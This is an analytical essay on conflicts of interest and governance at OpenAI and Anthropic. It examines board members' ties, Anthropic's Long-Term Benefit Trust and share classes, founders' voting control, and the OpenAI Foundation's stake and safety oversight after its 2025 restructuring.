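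These ties created conflicts of interest at both organizations. Open Philanthropy had to judge whether OpenAI deserved the money while its own co-founder lived with two OpenAI researchers. OpenAI later had a director whose wife worked for the executives he was supposed to oversee. Stock exchange rules would have disqualified him as an independent director, but they did not apply to OpenAI.

Disclosure let outsiders discount Open Philanthropy's praise of OpenAI, but they still couldn't know whether the grant would have been made without the friendships. One can reasonably argue that it would have been, since few organisations were working on advanced AI in 2017. The few people who worried about its dangers tended to know each other, which also made it hard to find a qualified reviewer without ties to either side.

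The conflict became much more serious when the Amodeis left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic. Karnofsky was now married to the president of a competitor, and he left OpenAI's board in 2021. Recusal would not have been enough, because almost anything a board discusses about products, hiring or research could help a rival.

Open Philanthropy kept an indirect connection to the board. Helen Toner, who had once worked there, became a director in the same year. Her employer, a research centre at Georgetown University, got most of its early money from Open Philanthropy. In October 2023, she co-wrote a paper that compared Anthropic's approach to releasing a model favourably with OpenAI's, and Altman complained that it could damage OpenAI. The paper was part of her job as a researcher, and there is no sign that Open Philanthropy asked her to write it. But that job required her to publish honest comparisons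 of AI companies, while as a director she had to consider their effect on OpenAI.

### Luke Muehlhauser at Anthropic

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. He left to focus on his grantmaking, and Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the data company Confluent, became a director.

Muehlhauser's two jobs overlapped more than Karnofsky's had. He recommended grants to groups that design rules for AI companies, and some of those rules would bind Anthropic. If a group proposed expensive testing requirements, he might think them good for the public and bad for Anthropic's finances. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation only partly eased that tension.

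Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic created a financial interest that had been absent at OpenAI. Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board before the shares were reportedly transferred to a nonprofit, so while he was a director, his employer's main donor stood to gain personally from the company's success. Muehlhauser did not necessarily represent Moskovitz as an investor, but his employer depended on a shareholder's money, and a board should take that tie seriously when deciding whether a director is independent.

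The arrangement also had advantages. Muehlhauser knew far more about AI risk than most outside directors. He wasn't paid to make Anthropic grow, and his main job did not depend on profit. By contrast, Yasmin Razavi, another Anthropic director, is a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital, whose funds own Anthropic shares, and she owes duties to investors who want those shares to rise.

Muehlhauser could have handled some of his conflicts by recusing himself from grants to groups that assessed Anthropic and from board decisions about bills that his grantees supported. But he worked on AI policy full time, so careful recusal would have made his expertise less useful to both organisations.

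### FTX's stake without a seat

Sam Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, invested $500 million in Anthropic, nearly 17 times Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. Rajesh cites court documents that date the investment to 2021, although Anthropic announced the funding round in April 2022.

Bankman-Fried was also one of the largest donors in the 2022 congressional elections. His publicly reported gifts went mainly to Democrats, but he later said he had given about as much to Republicans in ways that were harder to trace. He would have been well placed to influence an AI company if a donor's money alone were enough.

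FTX got no board seat and only non-voting shares. Amodei later said in an interview that he set these terms because he had seen enough warning signs about Bankman-Fried. As a result, when FTX collapsed in November 2022, months after the investment, Anthropic had to deal with a bankrupt shareholder, but not with a director facing criminal charges or a large block of votes controlled by a bankruptcy court.

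FTX could still have some influence over Anthropic even though its shares were non-voting. Anthropic needed the money in 2022, and a founder who hopes for another investment has a reason to listen to the last investor. That reason disappeared when FTX failed.

The bankruptcy estate sold about two-thirds of the stake in March 2024 for $884 million and the rest over the next few months. The proceeds went towards repaying FTX's customers and other creditors. A company owned by Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund Mubadala was the largest buyer in the March sale.

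Anthropic had some say over the buyers. Rajesh, citing a CNBC report, writes that the company had privately ruled out Saudi Arabia. The sale replaced a disgraced political donor with a shareholder owned by a foreign government. The new shareholder had its own interests in where AI companies build data centres and whom they supply, but it too received non-voting shares.

### Rules a company could adopt

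The easiest reform is to publish directors' and executives' political gifts in one place. Super PACs already report their donors to the FEC, but the reports can appear months after a gift, and state donations are in separate databases. Gifts to politically active nonprofits often don't become public. A company could ask its leaders to report all of these once a year, including gifts by their spouses. Quillin's $5 million would then appear beside Hastings' gifts. Some donors would object to losing their privacy, and a few might refuse to serve. But investors can already see how many shares each director owns, and Hastings' political gifts are worth about 25 times as much as his shares.

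Companies should also state that they will never reimburse a political gift. Federal law already prohibits giving in someone else's name, but companies still need to police this. Two FTX executives, Ryan Salame and Nishad Singh, pleaded guilty to campaign finance offences after making political donations with money from Bankman-Fried's businesses. An explicit ban lets auditors look for suspicious loans and bonuses near the dates of large gifts, but it won't stop an employer from paying a politically active executive more.

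Recusal works best for political spending. Before Anthropic gave money to a group, any director who had funded that group or its opponents could leave the discussion and let the others decide. This would disrupt the company little because such decisions are rare and easy to recognise. Recusal would be much harder to apply to lobbying because AI policy affects nearly every large decision at these companies. A director who had to leave whenever a party had taken a position would miss much of the board's work.

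A complete ban on gifts would go further, but California law prevents employers from forbidding employees to take part in politics, so OpenAI probably couldn't impose one on Brockman. Anthropic might be able to ask Hastings to accept one, since he is a director but not an employee.

Political balance on the board is a less intrusive option. US law requires it for some public bodies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, where no more than three of the five commissioners may belong to one party. A company could adopt a similar guideline, though Anthropic achieved some balance without one by choosing both Hastings and Liddell. Each may notice assumptions that the other misses, and officials from either party know someone on the board. But directors may start to act as delegates for their parties, or a board may pick people for their contacts when it needs someone who understands AI.

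Hastings once argued that politics could disqualify a director. In 2016, when he and the investor Peter Thiel sat on Facebook's board, he wrote to Thiel that supporting Trump showed "catastrophically bad judgment" and that he would say so in Thiel's evaluation. The New York Times published the exchange a year later. Both men stayed on the board, Hastings until 2019 and Thiel until 2022. A balanced board would need members who could disagree that strongly and still trust each other's judgment about the company.

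## Anthropic's trust and share classes: separating votes from ownership

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chose Reed Hastings as a director, owns a single share in Anthropic. The share pays nothing and the trust can't sell it, but it carries the power to elect and remove directors. Another share gives the seven co-founders a majority in most other shareholder votes. All other shareholders have either no vote or too few votes to win.

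Anthropic separated votes from ownership so that investors' desire for profit would not determine how it develops AI. The structure keeps outside investors from taking control. It does less to limit the power of the founders, who own roughly 13% of the issued shares and gained more power over the board through the listing.

### A trust with a purpose but no beneficiaries

Most trusts exist for particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's is a purpose trust under Delaware common law, with no beneficiaries and a purpose that matches the public benefit in the company's charter. The company can enforce the trust in court, as can groups of shareholders who have owned enough stock for long enough, but the public can't. The people best placed to sue the trustees are therefore the ones whose influence the trust exists to limit, although an investor would probably struggle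 to convince a judge that the trustees betrayed the trust's purpose by being cautious about AI.

Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that Anthropic first became a public benefit corporation and then added the trust, with special shares that let the trustees elect a growing number of directors. Directors of a public benefit corporation may put safety ahead of profit, but without the trust, shareholders would normally elect them all and could replace any who did.

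Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, in consultation with the company, for one-year terms. The original five were:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who now chairs the trust
- Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, a global health charity
- Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, which housed several effective altruism projects
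- Jason Matheny of RAND
- Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center

Matheny left within months to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano left in April 2024 for a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute. The trust then had only three members until Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined in June 2025. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, followed in January 2026.

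Christiano was the only original trustee who did technical research on AI safety, and neither Fontaine nor Cuéllar has that background. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That describes the trustees fairly, though people who choose directors may need to judge character well more than they need to understand how models work.

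### What "financially disinterested" covers

Trustees can be paid and still be financially disinterested, because a fixed fee gives them no reason to want a higher share price. The fee might make a trustee who needs the money reluctant to start a quarrel, but Anthropic's managers can't end the fee simply by declining to renew the trustee's term, because the other trustees vote on reappointments.

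The phrase does not obviously cover trustees' employers. Trustees have often run charities or think tanks, and Anthropic and its people have promised to give away shares worth about $250 billion. A trustee who owns no stock may still lead an organisation that hopes for a grant, and the grants will be larger if the share price rises. Matheny's resignation concerned a tie of this kind, through his employer rather than his own finances. Anthropic could bar trustees' employers from receiving money from its Public Benefit Fund, but some heads of large charities would then refuse to serve.

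### From one director to a majority

In September 2023, Anthropic promised that the trust would elect most of the board within four years. The trust made its first appointment in May 2024, when Jay Kreps became one of four directors. Hastings joined a year later, and Chris Liddell in February 2026. Anthropic did not say in its announcement who had chosen Liddell, but the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) inferred by elimination in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that it was the trust.

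Vas Narasimhan joined the board on 14 April 2026. Anthropic then announced that directors appointed by the trust made up a majority. They held four of the seven seats, about 17 months before the deadline.

The majority lasted only a few weeks, until Kreps resigned in May and left the board with three directors from the trust and three others. His seat was still empty on 7 October. According to loops, the charter in force at that time let the chief executive break a tied vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. For more than four months, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and the investor Yasmin Razavi could therefore win almost any vote on which they agreed. The trust could have ended this by filling the seat, and its failure to do so is one reason to doubt how actively it uses its power. In 2026, Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, answered "Kinda" to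 his own question of whether the trust really elected a majority as promised.

### Who elects the seven directors

The listing changed the terms for the empty seat. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust directly elects three directors and other shareholders elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that person requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Mowshowitz calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the rest.

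The table assumes that the six directors in office in October kept the same kind of seat.

| Director | Who elected them before the listing | Who elects them now |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Common shareholders | Class A and Class F shareholders |
| Daniela Amodei | Common shareholders | Class A and Class F shareholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Preferred shareholders with votes | Class A and Class F shareholders |
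| Reed Hastings | The trust | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | The trust | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | The trust | The trust |
| Seventh seat, vacant in early October 2026 | The trust | The trust, with the nominating committee's consent |

Anthropic says the trust's four seats, all of which it calls Class T seats, make up a majority of the authorised board. That count is correct, but the trust can now fill only three seats without anyone's approval, down from four before the listing. If the committee rejects every candidate for the trust's fourth seat, which is the board's seventh, the board stays evenly divided. If the new charter kept the chief executive's tie-breaking vote, a refusal would also leave him with the deciding vote on most matters.

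There is a reasonable case for requiring the committee's consent. A trust whose members work part time might choose someone who can't work with the other directors, and the appointment matters because the director would hold the swing vote on the board of a company worth more than $1 trillion. Neither the trust nor the committee can fill the seat alone. Still, the trust's majority was supposed to check the people who run the company, and it now depends on a committee where they have influence.

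### The controlled company exemption

The Nasdaq exemption that lets Daniela Amodei help nominate directors applies to any company in which one person, group or company holds more than half of the voting power for electing directors. That holder is usually a founder or a parent company. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report.

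The exemption would also let Anthropic do without a mostly independent board or an independent compensation committee, but Financial Express reports that the company plans to use it only for the nominating committee. Most of its directors are independent, as are all members of its audit and compensation committees.

Daniela Amodei's place on the committee would matter less at an ordinary company, where shareholders could vote against the committee's candidates. At Anthropic, the committee can block the appointment that gives the trust its majority. The trust's power to elect a majority of the board therefore legally allows a co-founder to sit on the committee that limits that power. Independent directors on the committee could still outvote her if there are enough of them, so the exemption alone doesn't prove that the founders control the seat.

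### Why the trust can't dismiss the chief executive

Only the board can dismiss the chief executive. The trust is a shareholder, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can exercise its authority only by choosing directors.

Suppose the trustees believe that Anthropic is about to release a dangerous model and that Amodei won't stop the release. They can urge the directors they elected to replace him. If those directors refuse, the trustees can remove them and elect others without any other shareholder's support. The new directors must still decide for themselves whether to replace him, because they owe their duties to the company and would breach those duties by simply following the trust's orders.

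Replacing directors might not produce enough votes to dismiss Dario Amodei. With all seven seats filled, the three new directors would need a fourth vote, and the trust can't remove the seventh director without the committee's consent. If the seventh seat were empty, the result could depend on whether Dario Amodei took part. If he left the meeting, the three directors would outnumber Daniela Amodei and Razavi. If he stayed and voted to keep his job, the vote would tie at three to three and the motion would fail.

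The trust has a stronger position when it tries to block something that needs board approval. For example, both the board and the shareholders must approve a sale of the company. If the seventh director sided with the trust's directors, they could stop a sale that the founders wanted. The founders could also use their shareholder votes to stop a sale that the trust's directors wanted.

The charter that loops examined requires Anthropic to give the trustees advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else or of most of the company's shares. The 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy also required the board to consult the trust before changing the policy. Neither provision gives the trustees a veto. For everything else, including a decision to shorten a model's testing, the trustees depend largely on what directors and managers choose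 to tell them.

### The other share classes

Besides the trust's Class T share, Anthropic has four classes of common stock, two that carry a claim on the company's value and two that carry only votes.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | None |
| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
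| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Full |
| N | Strategic partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Full |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which generally become Class A shares when sold to an unrelated buyer. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range*, seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting stock under the terms of the amended prospectus of 10 November.

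Non-voting shares stop a supplier from using its investment to elect directors who favour its contracts. They may also help companies satisfy competition regulators. In November 2024, the UK's regulator found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic.

But Anthropic's partners can have leverage without votes. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic has committed to spending $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's, "regardless of actual usage." *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A company that needs to meet a revenue target has a reason to release products sooner. The same exhibits cap Amazon's stake at 12%, but that doesn't limit how much computing power Anthropic needs from Amazon.

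Employees' Class E votes depend largely on their charitable pledges, so the weighting favours people who have committed to give their wealth away. It also favours those who had the most stock to pledge, who tend to be early staff.

### Founder LLC's 50.1%

The co-founders hold the Class F share through a limited liability company, Founder LLC. Each founder who is still a member has one vote on how to use the share, and the majority decides. Four of the seven can therefore direct the share's 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

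The single Class F share's votes increase with the number of Class A shares so that it always casts 50.1% of the total. The founders' 1.70 billion Class A shares are reportedly 22% of that class after the offering, which implies about 7.7 billion Class A shares and nearly 7.8 billion votes for the Class F share. If Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares, the Class F share would gain slightly more than a billion votes, so no new issue can dilute the founders' majority.

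The founders can also vote their own Class A shares, which share the other 49.9%. If all seven vote the same way, their total is:

50.1% + (22% × 49.9%) = 50.1% + 11.0% = 61.1%

This is probably a little too high. Financial Express points out that the holdings include some stock options and restricted stock, which their owners generally can't vote until they receive the actual shares. Dario Amodei's total also includes shares that other owners have authorised him to vote. According to Rijo, two charities own some of these, so they have the economic interest while Amodei casts the votes.

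Head Topics credits the founders with a 51% majority, but the cover of Anthropic's prospectus lists 50.1% for the Class F share. Another report put the founders' total at 51.1%, which would be right only if they together owned about 2% of the Class A shares, or roughly 155 million. Each of the seven has more than 240 million. The 51.1% may be a misprint for 61.1%.

If the founders gave away the 80% they have pledged and the recipients voted independently, their total would fall from 61.1% to about 52.3%. If the partners sold all their Class N shares and the buyers received votes, the total would fall to about 56.6%.

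Any four founders can decide any general shareholder vote through Founder LLC, though together they own only about 7.4% of the issued shares. That percentage is based on IBTimes Australia's figure of about 13.09 billion issued shares after the offering.

### What public shareholders can still do

Public shareholders do have votes, although the Los Angeles Times commentary *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) argues that they will have "zero voice" in how the company is run. The 825 million shares offered in the November filing were about 6.3% of all issued shares and would carry about 5.3% of the general votes. Each Class A share has about 84% of the voting weight it would have if every share, including Class N, had one vote. The Class F share reduces the voting weight of Class A shares, but the partners' lack of votes offsets much of that reduction.

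The commentary is right that public shareholders can't win a vote against the founders. In most listed companies, a large investor can threaten to persuade other shareholders to replace a director. At Anthropic, every other Class A holder could unite behind a candidate and still lose to Founder LLC.

Founders of technology companies often keep control through shares with extra votes. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, supporters believe this lets leaders plan for the long term without chasing quarterly results, while many index funds and governance advocates oppose it. Anthropic can also argue that a safety decision may cost money for years before anyone can tell whether it was wise, and that investors who could remove the board might not wait that long.

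However, shareholders sometimes push for more caution. Wang and colleagues give the example of Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg also has control. Activist shareholders raised children's safety at its annual meetings for years, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. If Anthropic's founders became careless, investors worried about a similar bill couldn't force a change.

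One advantage of Founder LLC over control by a single person is that Amodei needs the support of three other founders, only one of whom can be his sister. But the others have all worked with him for years, and each has shares worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Even if they disagree about what is safe, they would all lose about the same amount if Anthropic's value fell.

### When the founders leave

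Founder LLC's 50.1% does not shrink as members leave, so if only five founders remained in it, three of them could direct all of it. The Class F share disappears once most of the co-founders have gone, and the employees' Class E shares expire with it. Class A shareholders would then have all the votes on general matters.

They still couldn't take over the board quickly. The Standard reports that directors would serve three-year terms, with about a third of them up for election each year. Companies once used this structure to discourage hostile takeovers. It would slow down an investor who wanted to replace the founders' chosen directors, and the trust would continue to elect its own directors.

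The trust would probably gain the most, because no other shareholder would have a guaranteed majority. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic then. But he also expects the founders to keep their share until well after the period of rapid AI progress that the company anticipates. If he is right, the trust will have its full power only after many of the decisions Anthropic created it for.

### How the trust can be changed or ended

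Anthropic described the trust as an experiment in its 2023 announcement. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority was to rise as the trust gained board seats.

The charter separately protects the trust. According to *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, which analyzes an earlier version of the charter, amending it to modify the trust required a special shareholder vote and the approval of at least 75% of the board. Anthropic planned at the time to have five directors, three of them from the trust, so four would have had to agree. The founders and investors would therefore have needed the support of at least two of the trust's directors, whom the trust could have replaced before the vote.

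The version in force in early October 2026 allowed holders to convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only if the trust consented and several classes of shareholders approved by large majorities. loops inferred from this that any way of removing the trust against its will must be in the trust agreement. That agreement was still unpublished, as was a voting agreement that the trust appears to have joined and that might restrict whom it can appoint.

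Before the listing, reports said that overriding the trustees would require an 85% vote. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. The prospectus cover is consistent with this reading, because it gives Class E shares a vote on "certain limited matters", but it does not list those matters or the majority required.

If the 85% applied to all the general votes after the listing, the founders would start with 61.1% and need another 23.9 percentage points, which is more than three-fifths of everyone else's votes. Large investment funds could block the change if they thought the trust protected the company's reputation. On Mowshowitz's reading, those funds would have no say, and people who work at Anthropic or helped to found it would decide.

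Under either rule, outside investors can't abolish the trust on their own. This addresses the threat that most worried the trust's early critics, but it creates another. The founders might oppose the trustees in a dispute about a profitable but risky model, and they would need only their own staff's support to win.

How much protection the employees provide depends on the dispute. At OpenAI in November 2023, almost all the staff, many of whom owned equity whose value was at risk, backed the chief executive against the board. Anthropic's employees have similar reasons to protect the share price, including the gifts they have pledged. But many also joined because they worry about AI, and they would be better able than any outside shareholder to judge whether the trustees' fears were justified. They might well support the trust if the danger were clear, but if it were uncertain, they would probably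 believe colleagues they knew over trustees they had never met.

### The argument that the trust is powerless

In May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, argued that the trust might be powerless. Shareholders could overrule it by a majority whose size Anthropic had not disclosed, and the company had not published the agreement that set out the trust's powers. The public therefore could not tell whether a few investors could remove the trust's check on the company.

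Anthropic's main answer was that a new kind of institution needs a way to correct mistakes. If nobody could change the trust, the company might end up with incompetent or hostile trustees it could not remove. This is a good reason to have an override, but Anthropic could have published the terms without making mistakes harder to correct.

The company was also telling investors that the trust would not be too powerful. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, customers and investors asked the company's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, while Anthropic's must weigh shareholders' interests against the public benefit. But that duty doesn't prevent a board from dismissing a chief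 executive. Anthropic could hardly offer investors a trust with no influence over who ran the company and also satisfy critics who wanted it to have that influence.

The events of 2026 answer part of the criticism. The trust was able to appoint a board majority ahead of schedule. The prospectus confirms that strategic partners have no general vote, and that neither new shares nor changes in anyone's economic stake can reduce the trust's voting power. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the amended filing of 10 November kept the trust's board majority and the founders' 50.1%.

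The stronger worry, that the trust would give way to the founders, has more support now than in 2024. One of its four seats needs the committee's consent, and insiders may be able to overrule it. Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis told reporters that the trust can hold Anthropic accountable on AI safety only up to a point, according to Head Topics.

The trust still has some power. It can remove three directors at any time, and the resignation or dismissal of three well-known people would be a very public warning to regulators, customers and staff. Founders who expect to work with the trust for years also have a reason to avoid provoking it. This influence is hard to see from outside. There is no public sign that the trust has ever removed a director or opposed the founders on a major decision. That could mean the trustees agree with the founders, settle disagreements in private, or are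 unwilling to fight.

### Who lost influence and who gained it

Anthropic's early financial investors lost the most formal power. Before the listing, voting preferred shareholders elected Razavi, and Anthropic needed her approval to issue certain shares, such as those for new employee option plans, without triggering protections against dilution. An earlier charter went further, requiring either her consent or the votes of 61% of the directors for matters listed in a confidential agreement. Preferred shares normally become common shares when a company lists, and Founder LLC can now outvote all the owners of those shares in the election for her seat.

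Public investors had no influence to begin with and knew the terms when they bought their shares. Amazon, Google and the other partners had no general vote before or after, so their influence still comes from computing power and money.

The founders gained the most. They can decide who fills three seats, they have a say in the seventh through the nominating committee, and they can block any sale. Employees gained a formal vote on special matters. Investors can't dilute the trust's vote, and the trust now has more seats than in 2024, but it has less freedom to fill them than it had in the summer of 2026.

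Investors can still influence Anthropic by selling their shares, which share classes can't prevent. A sharp fall in the share price would reduce the founders' fortunes, the employees' pay and the value of every promised gift, and would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money for its next models by issuing stock. The people who hold the votes therefore have strong reasons to care what shareholders think.

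## OpenAI's foundation: a nonprofit that owns shares and appoints the directors

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints all the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company and owns roughly a fifth of it. The people who judge whether OpenAI's models are safe enough to release therefore run a charity whose wealth depends on how well those models sell. Anthropic's trust also elects directors, but it has no claim on the company's value.

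### The 2019 conflict rule

By 2019 OpenAI wanted billions of dollars for computing power, more than it expected to raise from donors. OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" partnership, OpenAI LP, which the nonprofit's board would control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. All investors and employees signed agreements putting the company's duty to its charter, a short statement of principles, ahead of their returns.

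Under a separate rule, only a minority of the directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time, and "only board members without such stakes can vote" on decisions where the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the mission. These always included decisions about payouts to investors and employees.

The nonprofit had eight directors in March 2019, so at most three could hold stakes. Suppose that Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who both worked for the partnership, held stakes, and that the rule also covered Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation had invested. Suppose also that all three wanted the partnership to pay investors $50 million. If everyone could vote, they would need only two more votes for a majority. Under the rule, they could not vote, and three of the other five directors, none of whom would gain from the payout, would have to approve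 it.

It is unclear from the published text whether a stake owned by a director's foundation counted. If it didn't count, Hoffman could have voted, and the payout would have needed four votes out of six.

The text also doesn't specify who decides which votes involve a conflict. That hardly matters for a payout, but a release date affects both safety and investors' returns, and if the board treated it as ordinary business, every director could vote. The rule also covered only stakes in the partnership, so it didn't apply to Sam Altman's investments in other companies or Holden Karnofsky's family tie to an OpenAI executive.

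### What happened when the board used its power

Altman's dismissal in November 2023 tested this design. According to Fortune (2023), the nonprofit's board had six seats, and no director could hold a financial interest in OpenAI. As described, that restriction is stricter than the 2019 rule, but it probably applied only to directors who did not work at OpenAI. One investor told Fortune that investors had not heard about the decision beforehand.

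Four directors voted to remove Altman: Sutskever and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. If Sutskever and Brockman held stakes and the board had applied the 2019 rule to exclude them, the three outsiders would still have outvoted Altman. The structure let directors without shares act against the investors' wishes, as OpenAI had intended.

Their decision lasted less than a week. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing power, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. Almost all the staff threatened to go, and many of them had been about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion. Although the conflict rule could keep people with stakes out of a vote, they could still leave the company.

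Money may not fully explain the employees' revolt. In a letter to California's attorney general, the campaign group Public Citizen quotes the board's statement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors gave no examples publicly, so employees may have backed him partly because they had seen no good reason not to. The board might have kept more of its staff if it could have pointed to a specific danger.

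The reversal also changed who controlled OpenAI. Of the six directors in office that day, only Altman and D'Angelo are on the foundation's board now.

Investors would probably have more leverage in a similar dispute today, and no rule about who may vote protects directors from that kind of pressure. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reports that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion of pay in shares. With losses that large, the company has to keep raising money. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion of the $50 billion raised from Amazon depends on OpenAI either listing its shares or reaching a technical milestone.

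### The October 2025 restructuring

OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, reviewed its plans for about a year (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). OpenAI dropped that proposal during the review, and neither state objected to the version it completed on 28 October 2025.

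Investors without votes still influenced the timing of OpenAI's restructuring. Sherwood News reports that OpenAI finished it before a year-end deadline, and that missing the deadline could have cost the company $20 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank.

The for-profit company is now a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, which has ordinary shares and no caps on investors' returns. Under the 2019 terms, if a first-round investor's $10 million grew to $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $4 billion. Under the new terms, the investor keeps the full $5 billion. In exchange, the foundation received a fixed stake and a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares later if the share price rises far enough.

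Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the foundation has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors for as long as it holds Class N stock. It can also remove them, but that power is not described as "sole", so other shareholders may also be able to remove a director. Only the foundation could fill the empty seat. (Anthropic also has Class N shares, but they generally have no vote.)

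The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its main assets, amend its governance guidelines, or create most kinds of new stock that carry a vote on directors. It does not need that approval to set the chief executive's pay or the budget, which the foundation can influence only through the directors it appoints.

### Safety decisions

The strongest condition is that OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security matters. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance the two.

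This is stricter than the duty of Anthropic's directors, but in one way weaker than OpenAI's own 2019 terms, which put the charter ahead of investors' returns in every decision. Someone now has to decide which decisions are about safety. Releasing a dangerous model plainly is a safety decision, but halving the safety research budget or promising a customer a model by March is less clearly one. The agreement doesn't define what counts as a safety decision, and directors who want to consider investors' returns have a reason to interpret the term narrowly.

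The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can demand changes or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend the company board's meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

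The conditions don't include the 2019 limit on directors' stakes, though OpenAI's internal conflict policies may still contain it. They require a majority of the company's directors to be independent, which means that they don't work there and have no interest that could compromise their judgement. An outsider could check the 2019 limit by asking who owned shares, but the new standard depends on directors' opinions of each other, because the company's board decides who qualifies as independent.

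### What the foundation's stake is worth

When the restructuring closed, the foundation owned 26% of OpenAI Group, a stake worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%.

The New York Times obtained the foundation's tax filing for the end of 2025. As quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the filing lists $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares. The total of $167 billion made the foundation the largest US charity by assets. It had started 2025 with about $14 million.

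Both the percentage and the value have changed since then. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) put the stake at "over $180 billion" in February, when investors valued the company at $730 billion before their new investment. The foundation therefore owned at least 24.7% then, and perhaps still 26%. By the end of March, new investment had raised the valuation to $852 billion, so the same shares made up about 21% or 22% of the company.

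In November, investors reportedly valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion (Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources). The round was so small that it barely changed the ownership percentages.

| Date | Valuation of OpenAI | Foundation's part | Value of its shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $500 billion | 26% | $130 billion |
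| February 2026, before new money | $730 billion | 24.7–26% | $180–190 billion |
| End of March 2026 | $852 billion | 21–22% | $180–190 billion |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | 21–22% | $260–275 billion |

The last two rows are estimates that leave out the warrant. They are a little too high if OpenAI has issued many shares to staff or used them to buy other companies. By the same calculation, Microsoft would own about 23%, unless it has bought more shares.

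### An endowment that grows with the risk

At the lower estimate, the foundation's shares are worth $260 billion. A 10% rise in OpenAI's valuation, to $1.375 trillion, would increase their value by $26 billion, and a 10% fall would reduce it by the same amount.

That is more than the foundation has promised to spend in total. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and to "AI resilience", its name for protecting society from AI's harms, but set no deadline (WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026). If the safety committee halts a major release and the valuation drops by a tenth, the foundation's directors can reasonably think the delay has cost more than their whole medical research programme.

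On paper, the California agreement bars this reasoning. The foundation is a shareholder, so the ban on considering shareholders' financial interests covers its own endowment. But OpenAI's mission is to make sure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and a director who reads that broadly could argue that curing diseases with the proceeds is part of the mission, and so consider the money despite the ban.

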